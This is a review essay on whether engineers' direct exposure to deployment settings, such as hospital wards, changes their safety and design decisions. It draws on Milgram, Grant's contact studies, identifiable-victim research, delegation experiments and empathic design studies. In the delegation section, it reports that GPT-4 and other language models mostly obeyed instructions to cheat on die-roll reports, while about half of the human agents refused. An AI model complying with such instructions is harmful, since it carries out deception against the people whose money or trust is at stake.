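# Does direct exposure to deployment settings change engineers' safety and design decisions?

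## What counts as exposure and how it could change a decision

Engineers usually work away from the people who use their products, so they learn how a product is used either second hand or by going to look. Suppose an engineer at a company that makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, reads in a report that nurses often silence the blockage alarm within seconds. A colleague spends a morning on the ward and sees why. Patients bend their arms, which kinks the tube and sets off the alarm. The nurse mutes it and straightens the arm, and twenty minutes later it happens again. The pump also uses the same tone for a kinked tube as for an empty drug bag. The engineer who read the report may well make the alarm louder or harder to silence, while the one who visited the ward is more likely to give the two faults different tones.

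Many companies, regulators and engineering teachers expect the visit to produce the safer pump. They may be right, but this expectation combines three claims: that the visitor comes back with something the report lacked, that the pump then changes, and that fewer patients are harmed as a result.

### Direct and mediated exposure

Exposure is direct when an engineer is present where people use a product, watches or talks with the people it affects, or uses it under their conditions. It is mediated when the engineer learns about these things through a source such as a report, a usage log, a survey or a colleague from sales. The deployment setting is the place, people, equipment and routines that surround the product in use. For the pump, this is the ward, with its night shifts and its dozen other alarms. Affected people are all those a product can help or harm, including patients, who never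 operate the pump.

The simplest form of direct exposure is a site visit. An engineer can also watch one user at work, though in a test room this shows how the user handles the buttons but not problems like kinked tubes. Working a shift goes further, since the engineer has to keep up with the routine. So does using the product under the user's conditions, such as programming a pump in gloves at four in the morning. Trying it at the engineer's own desk does not count, because those conditions are missing. A company can also put users on the team, for example by having a nurse sit in on design meetings for a year.

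These forms differ in strength as well as kind. Grant (2007), writing on how job design affects motivation, treats contact with the people one's work affects as a matter of degree, from none through occasional letters to intense daily interaction. Contact can vary in frequency, duration, physical closeness, how freely both sides express themselves and how many different groups it includes. A half-day hospital tour is low on nearly all of these. Grant also separates contact from impact, a distinction that matters in engineering because a car designer's work can affect a great many drivers the designer never meets. Grant's definitions differ from the ones used here in two ways. First, Grant counts a patient's letter as contact, while this report counts it as mediated exposure. Second, Grant includes only people whom employees believe they could benefit, while this report also treats people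 harmed by a product as affected, even if no one at the company had thought of them.

The distinction between direct and mediated exposure also applies to AI. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their alignment teams work on making the models behave as intended and detecting when they don't. People on these teams mostly know deployment through conversation data and reports, which are mediated exposure, and through their own use of the models. Their own use is direct exposure only to the extent that they use the models under the same conditions as other users. A researcher who has a model write code is in a similar situation to other programmers, but a very different one from a teenager asking it for advice at night.

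### Three routes to a design decision

A design decision is a choice that changes the product or its safeguards, not an attitude or a stated intention. Exposure could lead to one by giving engineers facts that nobody wrote down, making them more motivated to act, or changing who can demand a fix. Research on participation at work has long distinguished knowledge from motivation. *Cognitive and Motivational Frameworks in U.S. Research on Participation* (Wagner, Leana and colleagues, 1997) uses this distinction in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies.

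Engineers may need to visit a workplace because some information about it is hard to pass on. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel (1994) calls information sticky when it costs a lot to transfer to the person who needs it in a form that person can use. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people with a skill cannot state the rules they follow. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, but few of them know it. The amount of information is another obstacle. Nobody can tell in advance which details of a workplace will matter to a new machine, so a report certain to include them would have to describe everything about the workplace.

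*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) describes a new machine for assembling circuit boards that used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It failed in the factory whenever the board was light yellow. The factory staff knew that boards varied in colour, but the samples they had sent the developers happened to be green, and neither side thought to raise the subject. Colour became relevant only once the developers chose a camera and lighting that could not pick out metal against yellow. An engineer who toured the factory before that choice could have seen yellow boards without learning that their colour would cause a problem. The timing of a visit may therefore matter as much as the visit itself.

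Who visits the site also matters. When users of the same machine, a robot arm that places components on the boards, complained that parts were drifting out of position, the engineer questioned them by telephone and wrongly concluded that they were programming it badly. When he arrived at the plant, he immediately saw that two screws on the camera head had come loose. The users had been standing next to those screws but did not know enough about the design to see that they mattered. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) found that engineers could understand the nature of only 2 of 27 such problems without looking for themselves. On 33 of 35 visits to the plant, they mainly observed and tested equipment, with no significant joint inquiry with users, which makes this a nearly pure example of the facts route.

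The same machines also show the limits of exposure. Of the 27 problems, 22 were a surprise, and von Hippel and Tyre asked where the relevant information had been while the machines were being designed. In 10 cases, the designers already had the information but didn't use it. For example, they knew that the factory put solder paste on its boards, but they tested with adhesive tape because using solder would have meant following hazardous-materials rules in the lab. In the factory, parts slid off the mounds of paste. In 7 cases, the information did not yet exist, because people later changed the machine's surroundings or what they wanted. In the other 5, an early visit could have supplied a fact the designers lacked.

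If exposure matters only for the facts it provides, a good report should replace a visit. One engineer could go and brief the rest, and the advantage of going would shrink as logs and recordings improved. Human factors engineering, which studies how people use equipment and applies the findings to design so that errors are rarer and less harmful, partly relies on reports replacing visits. Its specialists can watch nurses at work and tell the designers what they find. The designers' own exposure is then mediated, though by an expert. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists better management of alarm signals and a lower risk of use error among the field's benefits for medical devices.

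The motivational account covers cases where an engineer may know that nurses silence the alarm and still rank the problem below forty other items. Grant argues that contact changes both people's awareness that their actions affect others and their concern for those others' welfare. In one of his examples, Microsoft developers often did not know how their programs affected users until the company let them watch users try new ones. But the facts route explains this example just as well, since a developer who watches someone get lost in a menu also learns which menu is confusing. Nearly every real visit combines information and motivation in this way.

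Nearness to the people affected may not be a strong motive. Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, reviewed 125 empirical papers on how the features of a moral issue relate to ethical decision-making. Proximity, roughly how near the decision-maker feels to those affected, was only weakly related to ethical decision-making, while the size of the consequences and the degree of social agreement were consistently and positively related to it. An engineer who learns how much harm a silenced alarm can cause may therefore be moved about as much as one who meets the patient.

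If exposure works by motivating engineers, it should change their decisions even when they learn nothing new, and briefing colleagues who stayed behind should not have the same effect. Motivated engineers should also put more effort into safety in general rather than into a particular fix. Those who lack the facts could even raise stronger concerns than those who have them.

The remaining possibility is that exposure could change a decision by giving users a say in it, which depends little on what engineers think or feel. A nurse on the design team with the authority to hold up a release can get the alarm changed whether or not anyone feels moved. Participatory design, in which the people who will use or be affected by a system help decide what it does, builds on this idea. *Challenges and Opportunities in Contemporary Participatory Design* (Robertson and Simonsen, 2012) describes how it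 took shape in the 1970s, partly through projects in which researchers and Scandinavian trade unions responded to the arrival of computers at work. Designers learn the realities of the job while users learn what the technology could do, and users are meant to be full partners throughout. User-centred design uses many of the same tools, such as workshops and prototypes, but it can leave every decision with the designers.

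Arnstein (1969) examines how much that difference matters in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, an essay on American city programmes. She ranks eight degrees of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and places consultation in the lower half because officials may hear people out and still be free to ignore them. At a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives pointed out that the city proposed four small playgrounds for the white district and two for theirs, in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. An official answered with a long technical explanation, and the meeting endorsed the plan unchanged, even though everyone there knew about the disparity. Arnstein also reports a case from Denver in which consultation was enough because officials were willing to be corrected. Planners there wanted to teach residents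 to avoid overpriced local shops, until residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed their cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

On this account, a visit by an engineer with no say over the alarm should achieve nothing, and users on the team should make a difference only where they can do more than advise. Drawing on earlier reviews, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) report in *Participatory AI* that most AI projects inform or consult people without sharing control, and that most participation comes late, after developers have settled the core architecture. They consider training foundation models, the large general models that frontier labs build, out of reach for any community-based process because of the capital and scale involved. They look for participation mainly in the systems that others build on top of these models.

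### The outcome ladder

Exposure can affect engineers' attitudes, the requirements they state, their design decisions, and harm in use. An effect at one of these levels is weak evidence of an effect at the next.

Suppose the pump company sends thirty engineers to the ward. Afterwards they rate patient safety as more important than before, which is a change in attitudes. Some of them write a requirement that the pump must distinguish a kinked tube from an empty bag. The company may then drop the requirement because a new alarm would mean months of fresh testing, but a researcher who checked only the requirements document would still have recorded a success. Or the company may ship a pump with a different tone for each problem, but nurses in a room with six pumps cannot tell the tones apart, so patients miss as many doses as before. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the engineers,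 for example if the hospital switches to tubing that does not kink.

Researchers in other fields make similar distinctions. The papers that Kusyk and Schwartz reviewed separate moral awareness, judgment, intention and behaviour, and *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) separates attitudinal and behavioural outcomes from productivity. The ladder goes one step past behaviour, because an engineer can act on a sincere intention and still build something that hurts people. That last step is the hardest to measure, because serious pump accidents may be so rare that one company would need years of records to notice a change, while a questionnaire takes an afternoon.

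### Why companies that send engineers out are different

Suppose a researcher compares twenty pump makers and finds fewer accidents among those whose engineers visit hospitals. The visits may have prevented accidents, but managers who pay for a week on the wards probably also pay for longer testing, and may let an engineer delay a launch. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the managers' commitment to safety, produces both the exposure and the better result. The bias can also run the other way. Some companies send engineers out only after something has gone badly wrong, so visits can appear to be associated with dangerous products. Those companies' records will often improve afterwards whatever the engineers did, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

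Individual engineers select themselves in much the same way. Those who volunteer for a night shift were probably already worried about alarms. Hospitals also choose whether to let engineers visit. Wards that accept visitors may be calmer and better staffed than those that refuse them, so engineers may see the least of the places where the pump is most dangerous.

Companies have more reason to publicise a visit that led to a new alarm than one that led nowhere. Even careful research can have the same bias. Both machines that Tyre and von Hippel studied were successes that the company copied for other factories, and the sample included only problems that had led to some change. It would have excluded a fault that an engineer visited the plant five times to fix before everybody gave up. The cases are therefore excellent evidence of how a visit can help, but they provide almost no evidence of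 how often visits help.

Random assignment deals with most of this. If a coin toss decides which engineers go to the ward, commitment and prior worry should be about equal in both groups. Where random assignment isn't possible, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment, in which an outside event, such as a new flight route, makes some factories easier to reach. Either method can show that visits matter without showing why. To separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of motivation, an experimenter also needs a group of engineers who stay at the office and receive everything the visitors found out in writing.

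## Experiments on distance and contact with people outside engineering

Psychologists can run experiments that control how close people are to those their actions affect, which companies rarely do. The participants have mostly been students, call-centre staff and members of the public, but these experiments come closest to isolating the effect of contact.

### Obedience and the nearness of the victim

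In 1961 and 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited people for what they believed was a study of learning. An experimenter ordered each participant to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version, the learner sat in the next room and pounded on the wall but did not cry out. Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts, though some sweated, trembled and stuttered. In an earlier pilot, the learner gave no response at all, and almost everyone reached 450 volts, according to Scientific American.

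Milgram then brought the learner closer. Obedience hardly changed when participants could hear him scream through the wall, with 25 of 40 giving the maximum shock. The number fell to 16 when he sat in the same room, and to 12 when participants had to hold his hand against the shock plate. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked these counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. They also describe a version in which participants only read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. An engineer's role is usually closer to that of these participants, because someone else is operating the product when it hurts a patient.

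Participants could already hear from the screams that the learner was in pain, so the fall from 25 to 16 looks like an effect of nearness rather than information, though sitting near him may also have made his pain more believable. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that tape recordings show the experimenter often going beyond the script to press people to continue. No version had more than 40 participants, so the difference between 16 and 12 could easily be chance. Milgram also ran the versions as separate experiments at different times and compared them afterwards, according to the psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, quoted in Medical Xpress (2024). A psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that researchers who went through Milgram's archives found that participants suffered more distress than he had suggested.

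Pooling the data makes up for the small samples but not for the other faults. Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that people obeyed less when the learner was nearer, even after allowing for other differences between the versions. A recent experiment suggests, less strongly, that a relationship with the learner also matters. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 participants who only tested the learner pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. They expected less obedience from participants who had taught him first, and the results partly supported this.

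### Five minutes with a scholarship student

Milgram's participants could help the learner only by refusing to go on. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) tested whether contact makes people work harder at a job that already helps someone. They studied 39 paid callers who phoned a university's former students to ask for donations. Seventeen callers spent five minutes reading a letter from a student whose scholarship the donations had helped to fund, then five minutes asking him questions in person. Twelve read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, so they had nearly the same facts without meeting him. The other ten carried on as usual.

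| Group | Minutes on the phone, before | Minutes, after | Money raised, before | Money raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the student (17 callers) | 108 | 261 | $186 | $503 |
| Read his letter (12) | 143 | 147 | $252 | $254 |
| No exposure (10) | 120 | 179 | $232 | $261 |

These are averages per caller for one week, measured two weeks before the meeting and a month after it. After the meeting, the callers who had met the student averaged higher than the others on both measures, with a Cohen's d of about 1.0 for each. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

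That is a very large effect for a five-minute conversation, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one elsewhere. Callers met the student if they were at work when he was available, so the groups also differed in their shifts. The callers who met him had started with the lowest averages, which left them more room to rise. They later raised clearly more money than either of the other groups, but their time on the phone did not differ significantly from that of callers with no exposure.

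Two laboratory experiments better separated the effect of contact from the effect of information. In the first, thirty students edited job application letters for "Eric", an actor, and all of them received a form with his photograph and his reasons for wanting work. Those who first chatted with him for about four minutes edited for 31 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the rest. In the second, which had 119 students in the analysis, some students only saw Eric at the door. If he needed the job to pay his rent and stay in college, according to his form, they worked about five minutes longer than students who never saw him. Seeing him made no difference if he only wanted spending money. Contact may therefore have little effect on engineers working on a feature whose failure would not hurt anyone much.

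All three experiments measured effort rather than judgment. A caller who stays on the phone longer will probably raise more money, but an engineer who spends extra hours making a pump's alarm louder may leave the ward worse off. Grant and colleagues timed the editing but did not report whether the letters improved. They also warn that their results may not extend to planning or choosing a strategy, which is largely what design decisions involve.

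Contact can also be unpleasant. Unlike the grateful scholarship student, a nurse whose pump has just failed may be furious, and Grant and colleagues cite research in which hostile encounters exhausted and demotivated staff. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020) combined 55 experimental results in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* and concluded that people disparage an innocent victim more when the victim's suffering has a stronger emotional impact on them. An engineer might therefore leave a distressing visit believing that the nurse should have been more careful.

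### One person in view, many out of view

Even if contact makes engineers care more, it may direct their concern to the wrong risks. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people $5 each to fill in a survey, then asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and a short description of one hungry girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to help one specific person more than many anonymous people. If the effect is strong, an engineer who meets one injured patient may neglect a larger danger that appears only in accident statistics.

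Later research gives little reason to think the identifiable victim effect is strong. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 studies in *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) and found a correlation of 0.05, which means that identifiability explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect appeared mainly under particular conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a child in poverty. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), Maier, Wong and Feldman ran a new version of the experiment by Small and colleagues and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the data were compatible with identifiability explaining at most 0.3% of the variation. Maier, Wong and Feldman also reanalysed the studies in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, and the correlation fell to 0.002 when they adjusted for the tendency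 of null results to go unpublished.

*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2024) used real money to test whether people are more generous to an identified person. In the first experiment, 1,765 people could take 60 pence and leave 10 for a child in need, or take 50 pence and leave 50. The generous option was chosen by 93% of people when the researchers had already picked the child and by 92% when they had not. Because nearly everyone was generous, the effect had little room to appear. A second experiment, which gave some participants the child's name and photograph, also found no effect.

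Hiding the child's payoff from some participants made a far bigger difference, even though they could reveal it for free by clicking a button. More than half never clicked, and generous choices fell to around 60%. This suggests that a visit may be valuable to engineers partly because they can't avoid seeing what happens there, whereas they can leave a usage log unopened. Participants who clicked were generous at least 97% of the time, but they were probably more generous to begin with.

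The psychologist Paul Bloom draws on the identifiable-victim effect in *Against Empathy* (2016), where he compares empathy, meaning feeling what another person feels, to a spotlight. We feel it for whoever is in view, especially people who resemble us, and it does not grow with the number of people in trouble. Bloom would rather base decisions on reasoned concern for everybody's welfare, which does not require sharing anyone's feelings. An engineer who has watched one patient suffer because of a missed alarm could add so many new alarms that nurses stop listening to any of them, which would harm patients the engineer never met.

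One objection to Bloom is that people who set empathy aside may have nothing to put in its place. Small and colleagues told half of their participants about the identifiable-victim effect before asking for money. Gifts to the girl dropped to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26, so the lesson only made people less generous. The objection would be strong if this experiment had held up, but Maier and colleagues found no identifiable-victim effect in their version, and so no bias for the lesson to correct. Their result also weakens Bloom's own case somewhat, because the effect is one of the main illustrations of his claim that empathy acts like a spotlight.

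A better reply is that the person an engineer meets often has the same problem as many people the engineer never meets. Grant and colleagues suggest that meeting one student may have led callers to care about all the students on scholarships. Similarly, a fix for one patient's kinked tube helps everyone who uses that pump. The reply works less well when interests conflict, as when a more sensitive alarm protects one patient but keeps six others awake. It might help if engineers could learn to feel for people they have not met, but quick methods look unpromising, as the title of *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025) indicates.

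### Acting through a machine

Programming a machine creates a kind of distance, because the person who makes the choice is absent when the machine carries it out. This distance made people behave better in some experiments and worse in others.

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people programmed self-driving cars to be more cooperative than they would be at the wheel when individual and collective interests conflicted. They attribute this to programming making selfish short-term rewards less salient. The study involved 1,225 volunteers in computerised experiments, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also found that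 delegating made people more public-spirited, in a game about avoiding a loss to the whole group.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found the reverse. Their participants rolled a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could profit by lying. In the first experiment, with 597 people, about 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others handed the reporting to a machine, and the share who did so honestly depended on how they instructed it:

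- About 75% were honest when they had to write down what the machine should report for each number.
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data for training it.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second experiment with 801 people gave very similar figures. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier on the conscience, because people can profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie.

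Much of the contradiction probably comes from what people had to specify. De Melo and colleagues' participants decided in advance how the vehicle should treat others, and no immediate reward tempted them. Köbis and colleagues' dial let people choose profit and leave the dishonest step to the machine. The stakes also differed, because a selfish driver makes other road users worse off, while a false die report takes a few cents from a research budget. Even so, people who wrote explicit rules for reporting the die were less honest than those who reported it themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

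Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and this share did not clearly differ between human and machine agents. About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they would have earned more by obeying, while GPT-4 and three other language models of that period mostly complied. A company that hands work to software may therefore lose employees who would have objected.

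An engineer who sets the pressure at which a pump's alarm sounds is writing an explicit rule in advance, much as De Melo and colleagues' participants did. An engineer who tells a supplier to halve the number of false alarms, or an AI developer who chooses training data and a goal, is doing something closer to turning the dial. Contact could still matter in either case, because De Melo and colleagues found that people's own experience influenced how they programmed the vehicle.

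### Engineers in teams and on budgets

Engineers also have managers and colleagues, and some of Milgram's other versions are closer to that situation. When two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to go on, 4 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock. Nine did when the experimenter left the room, and 1 did when participants could choose the voltage themselves. All three numbers are lower than the 12 who continued while holding the learner's hand down. Haslam and colleagues found that the experimenter's behaviour and the participant's relationship with the learner predicted obedience about equally well. So an engineer who returns from a ward to a manager intent on shipping the pump may need a colleague who objects at least as much as they need a second visit.

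Seeing harm could also affect people less if they believe in their work. Milgram came to think that obedient people stop feeling responsible for what they do, but *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes this explanation as increasingly unconvincing. *Shock Treatment* cites historical research on Nazi officials who knew what they were doing and were committed to it. Engineers are a far milder case, but those who are sure that their pump saves lives may think its benefits justify the accidents they witness.

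Training could make contact matter more or less. Engineers who analyse hazards for a living may not need to meet anyone to remember that a pump can kill. But they also know what to look for, like the engineer in Tyre and von Hippel's study who spotted the loose screws. The experiments on contact can't show whether training strengthens or weakens its effect, because their participants didn't need comparable expertise.

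A harder problem in applying these results to engineers is that engineers work within fixed budgets. Grant's callers could spend longer on the phone without neglecting anybody, but an engineer who spends another week on the alarm has a week less for the battery or the dosing software. None of the contact experiments had people divide a fixed amount of effort between someone they had met and others they had not. The results make it plausible that a visit would lead an engineer to work harder for a few weeks and to resist an order to ignore a danger seen at first hand. They cannot show whether the engineer would pick the right danger to work on. Doctors who have just seen a treatment harm a patient, and designers who try empathy exercises before designing a product, face a choice more like the engineer's.

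## Design experiments with student engineers and software developers

Design exercises can show how people divide their effort, because improving one property of a product usually means giving up some of another. Researchers have run such exercises mostly with engineering students, who have some training but don't risk losing customers. Other studies followed working software developers as they learned where users got stuck and decided what to fix.

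### A dialysis membrane and five scripted customers

*Influence of End Customer Exposure on Product Design* (Markovetz, Clark and colleagues, 2017) tested whether hearing from customers changes a design. It compared two sections of a second-year chemical engineering course at the University of Pittsburgh, each with 57 students in ten teams. For an hour a week over ten weeks, the students played Nephrotex, an online game in which they were interns at a company that makes dialysis membranes, which are used to clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Players choose a polymer, a processing method, a surfactant and a percentage of carbon nanotubes, and the software calculates how the membrane would perform.

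In one section, every team also held a focus group with simulated customers. Each team chose two of five characters: a patient on home dialysis, a kidney specialist, a hospital administrator, a senior figure in the dialysis industry and an official from Medicare, the American public insurance programme. The team then asked each one three questions from a list of ten. The other section had no focus group. In both sections, fictional colleagues inside the company told the teams what performance they wanted.

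The table gives the averages for the final designs, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) in brackets. Flux is how quickly fluid passes through the membrane, and blood cell reactivity is how strongly the patient's blood reacts to the membrane. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Property | Better when | No focus group | Focus group | p-value | Cohen's d, from the averages |
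|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (dollars) | Lower | 135 (10.8) | 114 (15.1) | 0.002 | 1.60 |
| Expected sales (units) | Higher | 750,000 (135,000) | 640,000 (237,000) | 0.222 | 0.57 |
| Reliability (hours) | Higher | 10.7 (2.5) | 9.7 (1.7) | 0.305 | 0.47 |
| Flux (m³ per m² per day) | Higher | 15.6 (1.3) | 16.0 (1.4) | 0.526 | 0.30 |
| Blood cell reactivity (ng/mL) | Lower | 42.2 (16.1) | 47.8 (14.1) | 0.421 | 0.37 |

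Teams that questioned customers designed membranes that cost $21 (about 16%) less, and no other difference was statistically significant. Markovetz and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 2.45 for cost, but their averages imply a d of about 1.6, since the typical spread within the sections was about $13.1. With ten teams on each side, a d of 1.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, which is the value they report, whereas a d of 2.45 would correspond to one below 0.0001. They also describe a large fall in expected sales, with a d of 1.15, but their averages imply 0.57. If the fall is real, questioning customers led teams to design membranes that fewer customers would buy, but it could easily be chance.

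An effect of 1.6 is still very large, but it is on price. Reliability and blood cell reactivity, the properties closest to patient safety, both got slightly worse. The loss of reliability may not matter much, since both sections were far above the game's top target of 5.5 hours. Average reactivity went from just inside the top target of 45 to just outside it. Either change could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out real harm. If focus groups reduced reliability by as much as the table shows, a study with ten teams a side would detect it less than one time in five.

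Markovetz and colleagues conclude that the focus group cut costs without lowering quality. They base this on a score that gave each design up to four points for each of the five properties. The sections averaged 15.3 with the focus group and 14.6 without. No available membrane could score more than 18 of the 20 points, so teams had to make trade-offs. But cost is one of the five properties, so a membrane's low cost can make up for points lost because it irritates the patient's blood.

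The customers' script largely explains why it was cost that changed. The kidney specialist and the Medicare official both said they would pay at most $80. The hospital administrator wanted membranes that only met the legal minimum for blood cell reactivity. The patient did not know what blood cell reactivity was, claimed to tolerate a lot of discomfort, and did not care about the price because insurance covered it. The teams therefore heard little reason to design a gentler membrane from the patient, the person a bad one would hurt. A different script might have led to a safer and more expensive product.

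Nobody in the experiment met a patient; the students read answers that the researchers had written and a kidney specialist had reviewed. Teams that asked more questions about cost did not design cheaper membranes, and the fictional colleagues had already told both sections what costs they were hoping for. The customers may therefore have changed how much teams cared about cost more than what they knew about it. The simplest explanation is still that the students learned a price limit, in which case a memo containing the same figure might have worked as well. With only ten teams in the focus group section, the data can't show which explanation is right.

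A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Markovetz and colleagues do not report assigning students to sections at random. One whole class had the focus group and another did not. If one class had more helpful mentors, or copied an early team's cheap design, the resulting difference would look like an effect of the focus group. The statistical tests treat the ten teams as independent, but the teams shared a course and probably talked to each other, so in practice the experiment compares one class with one other class.

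### Designing in oven mitts

In empathic experience design, before engineers redesign a product, they use it under conditions that make it difficult to use, such as wearing thick gloves that imitate arthritis or very cold fingers. This counts as direct exposure to the extent that the difficulty resembles one that users have.

In an engineering thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, Saunders describes an early experiment with 46 final-year mechanical engineering students. Working in nine small groups, they spent 15 minutes setting and switching off two cheap alarm clocks. Five of the groups also did this wearing blindfolds, headphones and oven mitts, first one at a time and then all at once. Everyone then drew three ideas for a new alarm clock and passed the sheets round for the others to add to.

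Saunders divided each design into features, such as the type of alarm, the display and the snooze control, and scored each feature for originality and technical feasibility:

| Score | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Common | Impossible |
| 4 | Interesting | Possible but technically difficult |
| 7 | Exceptional | Not difficult, but no existing solution |
| 10 | Genius | A solution is already on the market |

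Each design received the originality score of its most original feature and the feasibility score of its least feasible one. Originality scores depended on the evaluator's opinion, while feasibility scores came from a set of yes-or-no questions.

The groups that had used the blindfolds and mitts produced designs that were more original but harder to build. About 37% of their designs had an exceptional feature or better, compared with 23% in the other groups, but 22% had a feature that was impossible or technically difficult, compared with 10%. Many of their clocks had open faces, so that users could feel the hands, or controls marked in Braille. The p-values were 0.02 for originality and 0.05 for feasibility, from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would roughly double both, so the difference in feasibility would no longer be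 significant. The designs within a group were also not independent, because the students passed the sheets round and one student could add the same feature to several designs, as one did with a helicopter on five of them.

Later results were more favourable. In *An experimental investigation of the effectiveness of empathic experience design*, Johnson, Genco and colleagues tested the method with two products and found more original features in the way people interact with a product, with no loss of feasibility. Overall originality also rose for products that already existed in many versions, which they take as a sign that the method helps designers get away from familiar ideas. *An empirical study of the effectiveness of empathic experience design*, a thesis in which students redesigned an alarm clock or a litter collector, reports a similar pattern. It covers sensory, physical and cognitive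 difficulties but names only the sensory and physical ones as effective.

These experiments can't show whether struggling with the task itself affected the students' designs. A blindfold makes a clock hard to set, but it also strongly hints that the designer should think about people who can't see. Students in Saunders's experiment said the equipment made them fixate on designs for disabled users. To separate the two effects, a control group would need the same hint in writing, such as a note that some customers are blind or have stiff hands. If that group also drew open clock faces, the written hint would be enough to prompt such designs.

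Struggling with a product can also narrow what people notice. In a separate study, Saunders interviewed 24 people while they put up a two-person tent, ten of them wearing oven mitts in a nearly dark room. Those ten suggested more than 2.5 times as many latent needs as the others, meaning requests for something unexpected, such as instructions printed on the side of the tent. But before the interviewer raised any particular topic, they mentioned an average of 3.7 kinds of need, compared with 5.8 for the others. They made almost no comments about durability because they could not feel the fabric.

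Comments about safety, such as the risk of tripping over a guide wire, fell from 0.4 to 0.2 per person. Saunders did not test this difference, and the method of counting may explain some of it, because unexpected requests about safety went into the latent category instead. A real effect would not be surprising, though, since an engineer who spends a night shift struggling with an awkward pump menu may come back with a good idea for the menu but not remember other hazards, such as a frayed power cable behind the bed.

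Exercises that try to build empathy without physical difficulty have had mixed results. Across five studies, *Head vs. Heart* (2019) found that people produced more original ideas when they imagined users' feelings than when they imagined users objectively. *The effects of empathy priming on ideation* found that people who started from an empathy map, a chart of what a user thinks and feels, produced more novel ideas. It found no significant effect from a persona, an invented profile of a typical user.

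Alsager Alzayed, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Does empathy lead to creativity?*, review mixed evidence. In an experiment by Chung and Joo, watching a video about the user lowered designers' scores for their concepts. In another, by van Rijn and colleagues, teams had an hour to design something for autistic children. Teams that spent longer discussing facts about the children produced designs that five caregivers judged to be a better fit for the children's needs. This supports the idea that exposure helps by supplying facts, although these teams may simply have been more careful.

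Originality is a poor measure of safety. A nurse who moves between six pumps may be safest if they all work the same way, and an original control could cause errors until staff got used to it. The feasibility score measures how easily a company could build the product, so it doesn't capture what could go wrong when somebody uses it either.

### What simulations teach about disability

Critics argue that these exercises give designers a false picture of disabled people. Someone who puts on a blindfold experiences the first few minutes of being blind, without the skills that blind people develop over time. *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015) reports that simulating a physical disability made people judge disabled people as less capable and less able to adapt. The National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Simulations* (2017) describes research in which about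 half of the students who had worn blindfolds thought that blind people have trouble living independently, compared with about a third of the other students.

This mistake could easily affect a design. An engineer who has struggled to use a pump while blindfolded might conclude that blind patients cannot manage one at home, and lock the controls so that only a carer can use them. But a blind patient who has run a household for thirty years might need only a raised mark on one button.

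People also may not notice that their understanding is wrong. In *Crip for a Day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) randomly assigned 60 undergraduates, some of them disabled, to activities that simulated dyslexia, hearing loss or a mobility impairment, then ran a laboratory experiment on 50 more. Participants reported more empathetic concern and a better understanding of disability, but the researchers concluded that the simulations also caused distress and did not improve attitudes towards disabled people. According to a summary by paraplegie.ch, an online community for people with spinal cord injuries, participants who used wheelchairs or simulated dyslexia felt particularly anxious, embarrassed and helpless.

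The distress may also matter for design. In earlier work, Alsager Alzayed and colleagues found that designers' concern for others can help them generate ideas, while a tendency to feel distressed at others' suffering hinders them. But those are lasting traits, and 15 minutes in a wheelchair may not have the same effect.

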